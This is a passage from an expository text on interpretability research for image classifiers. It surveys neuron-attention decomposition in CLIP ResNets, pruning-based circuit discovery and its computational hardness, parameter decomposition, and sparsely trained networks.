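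This channel was typical of its block. On 86% of the block's channels, the shortcut supplied more than 90% of the sum when the input was an image synthesized for the channel. Longon measured the opposite in ResNet-18, where the last block overwrote its input on every channel. The two results come from different networks and different measures, and both rely on synthesized images, so neither establishes a general rule about the last block.

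Bottleneck blocks cause a third difficulty. InceptionV1 also has narrow 1 × 1 layers, which are often polysemantic because they compress a lot of information into few channels. *Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping these layers by ignoring the ReLU and multiplying together the weights on either side, but this same calculation failed for the boundary detector.

Multiplying out the weights of a whole ResNet block means ignoring two ReLUs, and it leaves more numbers to examine. A typical block in conv4_x has only 1,114,112 convolution weights because its bottleneck saves parameters. The multiplied-out version has a 3 × 3 grid for each pair of the block's 1,024 input and 1,024 output channels, which makes 9,437,184 numbers, more than eight times as many.

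### Units paired with attention heads

Some connections in a ResNet can still be traced exactly. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the end of a large CLIP ResNet, where the network uses attention pooling instead of average pooling. Each of 48 "heads" calculates a different weighted average over the grid positions, with weights that depend on the photograph.

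Let $z_i^n$ be the activation of unit $n$ at position $i$, and $a_i^h$ the weight that head $h$ gives to that position. The unit's contribution to the output through this head is

$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h\, z_i^n\Big)\, w^{n,h},$$

where $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed list of numbers. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 at one position and 1 at another. A head that gives the first position 90% of the weight turns this into 3.7, and a head that gives the second position 90% turns it into 1.3. Apart from constants, the contributions of all pairs of units and heads add up to the network's output.

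A program can compare CLIP's output with text, so it can also compare each unit-head pair's contribution with text. Unit 624 responds to butterflies in general, but when paired with head 21, it contributes most for photographs of clothing with butterflies on it.

When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with a single direction of varying strength, the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Using one direction per unit lowered it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from the formula, although they present it as a finding. The part in brackets is one number and $w^{n,h}$ never changes, so a pair's contribution has only one direction to begin with.

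They then kept the most important 20% of pairs and replaced each of the others with its average, which reduced accuracy by only about 5%. But the network has 3,072 units and 147,456 pairs at this point, so 20% is still about 29,500 pairs. Many pairs are also still polysemantic, although pairs were more likely than units to have top images that were closely alike.

Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to outline objects in photographs 15% better than earlier methods for CLIP ResNets that need no extra training.

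The method explains only the last step of a ResNet's computation, because the ReLU after each addition prevents it from tracing further back. It shows how the butterfly unit affects the output but not how the network recognizes a butterfly. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the weighted sum in the final layer already shows a unit's effect on the output just as exactly.

### Letting a program find the circuit

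Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. A common approach is to choose one unit, score every connection by how much it contributes to that unit's activation, and delete the connections with the lowest scores. The remaining connections should still produce roughly the same activation.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) prunes whole filter grids instead of single weights, which gives diagrams like the hand-drawn ones. The method can also look for a separate circuit for each image that activates a unit. For a polysemantic unit, this can separate the connections behind its different meanings.

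*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* prunes AlexNet to find a circuit for each of its 1,000 category outputs, then measures how well each circuit can replace the original output unit. For half of the categories, a circuit with no more than 5.0% of the connections reached 85% of the unpruned score. This is a large reduction, but 5% of AlexNet's 60 million parameters would still be 3 million, too many for a person to read one by one.

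*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concept instead of a unit. A user supplies a few example images, and the program traces how activations in different layers depend on each other. Editing the circuits it found changed the models' outputs, and some edits protected large pretrained models against attacks. But a person can control a network this way without being able to say what each step in a circuit computes.

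### How hard the search is in the worst case

A program that deletes connections one after another may miss a smaller circuit that works just as well. Checking every possible circuit is infeasible, since ResNet-50's 22,720 units have about $10^{6839}$ subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined whether a better search method could avoid this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They precisely defined many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest part of a network that still gives the same answer. For many versions, they proved that no program can solve every case efficiently, given standard assumptions in computer science. Several remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough, but some more modest versions can be solved efficiently.

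The proofs are about multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions. A convolutional network applied to a one-pixel image is a multilayer perceptron, so allowing convolutions cannot make the worst case easier.

These results rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, but they do not show that finding circuits in a trained ResNet is hard. A worst case can be a network that someone built to hide its structure, like the classifiers whose visualizations show donuts. Training on photographs may produce more orderly networks, and the curve detectors are an example of such order. But nobody has proved that circuits in trained ResNets are easy to find.

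Researchers also don't need the smallest circuit. They could delete units one at a time until deleting any remaining unit would change the answer too much. For ResNet-50 this takes at most about 258 million tests, which is still many but far fewer than $10^{6839}$. The resulting circuit may be larger than necessary, and it can depend on the order of the deletions, so two researchers could find different circuits for "goldfish" that both pass the same test.

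### Splitting the parameters themselves

All these methods take units or directions as given and then look for connections between them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed starting from the network's parameters instead, which they write as a sum of components. They train the components with three aims: the components should add up to the original parameters, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be simple.

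A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one component, even though it uses all four original weights. A component can also extend over several layers, which might suit a ResNet, where several blocks can contribute to the same feature.

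Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including one with superposition, but their method needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a version that needs less computation, and used it on slightly larger networks. Neither paper decomposes an image classifier of ResNet-50's size. The amount of computation matters at that size, because 1,000 components would contain 25.6 billion numbers if each had as many entries as ResNet-50 has parameters.

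### Training networks that are easier to trace

Another option is to train new networks with fewer connections instead of analyzing existing ones. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) are the clearest example. In the sparsest of them, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For simple tasks, the sparse transformers' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary networks with the same error.

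The sparser networks were less capable for their size. Making them larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, which is about at that limit.

None of this work used images. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has a tool for tracing these circuits in a model of Python code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists transferring methods to models other than transformers as an open problem. Convolutions could make a sparsely trained network easier to read, because each remaining weight would also have a position, as in the car detector. An experiment could test this by training a small ResNet sparsely and comparing the size of its circuits with those of an ordinary ResNet of equal accuracy.

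For image classifiers, researchers have mostly simplified the last layer. *QPM* (Norrenbrock and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier with a final layer whose weights are all zero or one, and which typically assigns each category five features. Its successor *CHiQPM* (2025) keeps 99% of the accuracy of comparable classifiers without this restriction. A person can compare two categories in these models by looking at ten features instead of 4,096 weights. But the features still come from a deep network with ordinary weights, and explaining how it computes any one of them would still require tracing the same blocks and shortcuts.
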